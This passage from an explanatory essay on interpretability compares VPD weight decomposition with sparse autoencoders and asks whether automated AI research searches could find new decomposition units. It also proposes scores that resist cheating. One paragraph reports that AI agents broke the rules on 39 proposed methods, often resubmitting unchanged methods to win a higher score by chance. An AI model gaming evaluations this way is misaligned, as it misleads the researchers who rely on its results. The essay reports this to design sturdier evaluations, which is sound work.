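Without the frequency term, one subcomponent could hold several unrelated mechanisms. Two subcomponents that write along the same direction U sum to the rank-one matrix U(V₁ + V₂)ᵀ, so they can be merged into one. Suppose each matters at three tokens in a batch, with no tokens in common. The importance term sums to 6 whether they are merged or separate. The frequency term is 6 × log₂7 = 16.8 for the merged version and 2 × 3 × log₂4 = 12 for the separate one, so training favors keeping them separate.

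### Why every combination has to work

The masks make the test much stricter than deleting everything unimportant at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to some output and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only one changes the output by 5, so both count as important under VPD's rule.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example. For every input in the training data, someone could invent a separate component that reproduces the model's output on that input, and label it important only there. One last component makes the sum equal the original weights. This decomposition uses a single component per input and reconstructs every output perfectly, but it is a lookup table that a person could build without looking inside the model. The any-combination rule excludes it, because the components for all the other inputs can be partly switched on at the same time,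 which would ruin the output.

The rule also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents accounts for the model's behavior on one text and another set does so for a second text, the two sets together should account for its behavior on both.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on a public text collection. They split its 24 weight matrices into subcomponents, leaving out the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents ended up in use. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, matter at any one token.

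The next table shows how well the model predicts new text when some of its subcomponents are switched off. The last column gives the share of the original training run that the model had completed when it had the same loss.

| Which subcomponents stay on | Loss | Share of training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
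| Only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A model that performs as it did after an eighth of its training has lost a good deal. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents recovered performance equivalent to about 10% of GPT-4's training, whereas VPD replaced weights in every layer. The figures are only loosely comparable, because developers may have trained the two models with different efficiency.

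The any-combination rule holds only against weak attacks. When gradient ascent had 20 steps to find the most damaging masks, the KL divergence was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 with 80 steps and 40.2 with 320, compared with about 67 when every weight matrix is set to zero. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore badly damages the model, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge.

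Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate what a layer computes. When each method used its standard training loss, VPD lost less accuracy for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when they matched the objectives, although VPD was less sensitive to the choice of objective. VPD also avoided feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks a general latent into many narrow ones. With eight times as many subcomponents available, VPD still used roughly 6,500 to 7,000, while the number of transcoder latents in use grew in step with the dictionary's size.

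Some of the subcomponents are easy to interpret. In the second layer, one responds to forms of the verb "to be" and another to the word "it", and together they detect phrases such as "it is". Both are spread across several attention heads, which transformers use to move information between tokens. Dictionary methods have struggled with computations spread over heads. Bushnaq and colleagues also changed how the model predicts emoticons by editing one vector of one subcomponent by hand.

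### What changed, and when

Three things differ between an SAE and VPD:

| | Sparse autoencoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| Object it splits | The activations at one layer, separately for each input | The weight matrices, which are the same for every input |
| Unit | A latent, which adds one direction to the reconstruction | A rank-one matrix, which reads one direction and writes another |
| Test of faithfulness | The active latents add up to something close to the activations | The model's output stays nearly the same when any mix of unimportant parts is weakened or removed |

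Some of these changes came before VPD. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from 2025, introduced splitting the weights into components so that each input uses only a few. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from later that year, needed less compute and already had rank-one subcomponents, a causal importance function and random masks. Both papers used mostly toy models, although another team applied SPD to parts of GPT-2. VPD's main additions are the adversarial and frequency terms. In July 2026, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* introduced a version that needs less compute because it recovers only the mechanisms a model uses on chosen data.

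By the grades used here, APD introduced a new unit and VPD is a variant of SPD. A search that started from SPD's code could plausibly have found VPD, since GPT-4, Gemini and Claude all added loss terms in their searches. To reach APD from an SAE, a search would have had to change all three rows of the table, and no search covered here has made a change that large.

### Why a search might find only variants

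The interface alone can rule out some kinds of decomposition. If the proposer writes a function that receives activations and returns a reconstruction, that function can't split the weights because it never receives them. It also can't run the network with some parts removed, so it can't apply VPD's test.

A narrow benchmark can limit the search even when the interface is wide. SynthSAEBench, which Claude worked on, consists of artificial vectors that don't come from a network, so there were no weights to split. Its F1 and MCC scores also require a method to produce latents with directions, so a method that produces another kind of part would get no score.

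Planted features also favor methods that share the benchmark's assumptions, in this case that every feature is a straight direction. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) describes the activations of real networks as curved surfaces that an SAE covers with flat patches. If that picture is right, a method that modeled the curves directly might work better on real networks, but it would gain nothing on data without curves.

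The remaining obstacle is that language models tend to propose methods close to existing ones. The searches described so far produced mostly variants and recombinations, even when Sygkounas and colleagues banned the standard mechanisms. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides a much larger set of records, in which Claude agents proposed 1,601 methods for training unwanted behavior out of language models. The agents usually settled on the method that was most common in the literature. For sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly DPO.

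Unusual proposals are not necessarily good either. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by language models with human researchers' papers in the same fields. When experts reviewed a sample without knowing the source, the proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. This suggests most of these ideas were weak, rather than good ideas that researchers had overlooked.

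### Why it might go further

Language models may still be able to write down a new kind of unit. VPD is a loss function with only five terms, and Goodfire has released the code. A language model with access to the weights could have written it, but deciding to split the weights at all was harder than writing the loss.

Language models sometimes contribute ideas that their supervisors don't know. Claude, for example, took its single correction step from a 2010 paper that Chanin had never heard of. The new predictions in DiscoRL suggest that a search can also give meaning to quantities that researchers leave undefined, although the neural network that did this was not a language model.

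An experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggests that agents' tendency to stay close to the literature is partly a default that researchers can change. Two extra agents could proceed only with methods that another language model rated as sufficiently novel. The novelty score of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Ideas from experienced human researchers scored 36 and 41, respectively. The novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks that the agents were optimizing. In a separate audit, the novel method for power seeking did much better than the usual method, but the one for sycophancy did worse. However, the novelty scores came from a language model, and there were only two such runs.

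The best evidence comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem about how hard it is to find good approximate solutions. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. The proof has a version in Lean, a program that checks every step. FunSearch's record cap set, which anyone can verify by counting, is an earlier, smaller example.

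A proof checker can test whether an argument is valid regardless of how familiar it is, but decomposition has no comparable test. Shi and colleagues point out that accurate reconstruction alone can't distinguish one set of underlying features from another that fits the same data, so a search that optimizes only reconstruction wouldn't favor the true parts. Whether a search could find a new unit therefore depends mainly on whether anyone can write a score that accepts unfamiliar units and rejects meaningless ones. I think this matters more than the proposer's creativity, since the mathematical results show that language models can produce new constructions when the score allows it.

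### Strong with a score, weak without one

The same study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner shows how well AI agents do when a score exists. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and separate software scored the result on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark the software computed

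closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

which is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closes. Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents optimized the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve.

On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced researchers had contributed ideas, with up to eight hours for each. The agents overtook the best human idea after about six hours on average. That comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

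Two details matter for a search over decomposition methods. When the agents optimized for a single benchmark, the resulting method did not generalize. The agents also broke the rules with 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases they resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner add that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure has no benchmark. People must then judge which ideas are worth pursuing, and language models have so far been poor at this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human. Almost all the others scored within two standard errors of chance. In a rerun that Sarah Wang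 published in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The best model did better, at 69%, on pairs that answered different questions. Experts' preferences matched only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals, barely above chance. Choosing a search score for decomposition requires the same kind of judgment, so for now people will probably have to do it.

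### Scores that do not assume a dictionary

Four kinds of score could apply to latents, neurons, pieces of weights or a kind of component nobody has thought of. A poorly designed search could do well on any of these scores without finding a good decomposition.

**Adversarial ablation** generalizes VPD's test. The candidate method names the parts that matter on an input, and an attack looks for the most damaging way to weaken the rest. A method could cheat by calling every part important, which leaves nothing to attack, or by treating the whole network as one part. The score therefore has to count the important parts and limit their size. A candidate could also pass because the attack is weak, as VPD's own figures for 20 and 320 steps suggest, so the evaluators should use several attacks that the proposer can't see. A test can also be too strict. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy case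 in which an attack exploits random interference from unused circuits and so rejects a decomposition that most people would accept. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

**Description length** counts the bits needed to explain what the network does. Identifying one of VPD's 9,972 active subcomponents takes about 13.3 bits, so listing the 205 that matter at a token takes about 2,700 bits. Identifying one of the lookup table's million entries takes only 20 bits, so the table scores worse only if the measure also counts the table itself, which contains a million separate components. Another way to get a very short description without explaining anything is to let it call the original network as a subroutine.

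Even an accurate count of the parameters in use may be the wrong measure. Bushnaq and colleagues note that a short list of those parameters is not the same as a short description of the computation, and that the field lacks a general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

**Predicting the effect of edits** is closer to what researchers want from a decomposition. The evaluators change the network, for example by weakening some weights, and the candidate method forecasts the new output. One possible score is

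1 − D(edited, forecast) / D(edited, original)

where D is the KL divergence. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast of no change scores 0. If an edit moves the output by 0.5 and the forecast misses by 0.1, the score is 0.8. A candidate could cheat by running the edited network and copying the answer, so the forecasting code must not have access to it. If the candidate chose the edits, it could pick easy ones. The evaluators' choice can be unfair too, because edits to single neurons favor methods whose parts are neurons. A mixture of edits would reduce this bias.

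**Stability between training runs** can be measured without knowing the correct decomposition. Nelson and colleagues show that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data are likely to learn different latents. If two runs disagree, at least one of them has missed the true parts. Nelson and colleagues also prove that agreement on the dictionary is not enough, since for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents. Stability can rule out bad methods, but it doesn't show that a method is good, because simply listing the network's individual weights gives the same answer every time and provides no insight.

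Since each score has a different weakness, a search could combine them with a geometric mean, as the alignment agents did. A candidate that scores zero on any one of them would then score zero overall.

### Are neurons already the right parts?

Some researchers doubt that decomposing networks requires a new unit. Decomposition methods became popular because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, but several studies from 2026 challenge that view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's features as sparsely as SAEs do.

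In October, Cammarata of Goodfire, the company behind VPD, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its most famous evidence. That evidence is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata also criticizes researchers for designing ever more elaborate reconstruction objectives while usually ignoring the original network. An automated search for better SAEs would speed up the same practice.

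Two more studies followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons in a language model are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output rather than what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. For example, one neuron's activations look unrelated because it responds to text about both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the writer of John's Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

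Recent evidence also points the other way. Tigges and colleagues' figures on sparsity come from one model, in which keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each active block raised the loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But they needed more neurons per token, with the largest Gemma 3 model needing about twenty times as many as the smallest. An explanation with that many parts may be too long to read. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* also reports two skeptical replies to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less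 than 0.01% of a top model's workings.

Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Decomposing a network into neurons also leaves out the attention layers, which VPD covers.

If neurons turn out to be the right parts, the search's best answer would be the field's oldest unit, and a high grade for novelty would be a bad sign. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the goal of fully decomposing networks and toward work that could help AI safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

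### A wider interface and a decisive experiment

A search that could settle the question needs an interface that does not fix the unit in advance. Each candidate program could receive a frozen network, its weights, some text and a compute budget, with permission to run the network and alter it. It would return three functions:

- `remove` takes a list of parts, each with a strength from 0 to 1, and returns the altered network.
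- `importance` estimates how much each part matters on a given input.
- `forecast` predicts the effect of an edit without running the edited network.

Neurons, SAE latents and VPD's subcomponents all fit this interface. `remove` would scale a neuron's output, subtract a latent's direction from the activations, or apply a mask to a subcomponent.

Before any search, researchers should test the scoring software on methods of known quality. The lookup table and the program that labels every part important should score close to zero, and neurons, SAEs and VPD should score clearly higher. If they don't, the score is flawed and a search would only exploit the flaw. The scoring software should also run where the agent can't access it and retrain each finalist with fresh random seeds, because the alignment agents so often resubmitted old methods.

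Compute is an obstacle, because testing each candidate requires training a decomposition. Early stages could use toy networks with known mechanisms, as long as these are of several kinds and not all linear directions. Later stages could decompose a small language model on a narrow set of texts, as the targeted version of VPD does.

The experiment would compare two groups of five searches, all with the same proposer, budget and interface. Every search would start from a program that treats the whole network as one part, and the prompts would forbid dictionary learning, parameter decomposition and neurons. One group would optimize reconstruction error and sparsity, and the other would optimize the four scores above. Experts would grade each winning program's novelty without knowing which group it came from, and its quality would be measured on held-out networks with a different architecture.

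If only the second group found new units that held up on the locked networks, the score would have been the main obstacle. If five of the ten searches succeeded and the score made no difference, all five would fall in the second group only once in 252 times. If both groups produced disguised dictionaries, the proposer would be the more likely limit. A separate run could test whether an older model, whose training data ended before APD appeared, reinvents parameter decomposition, although a failure might only reflect a weaker model.

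A complete failure would be harder to interpret, because even if each search had a 5% chance of finding a new unit, all ten would fail about 60% of the time.
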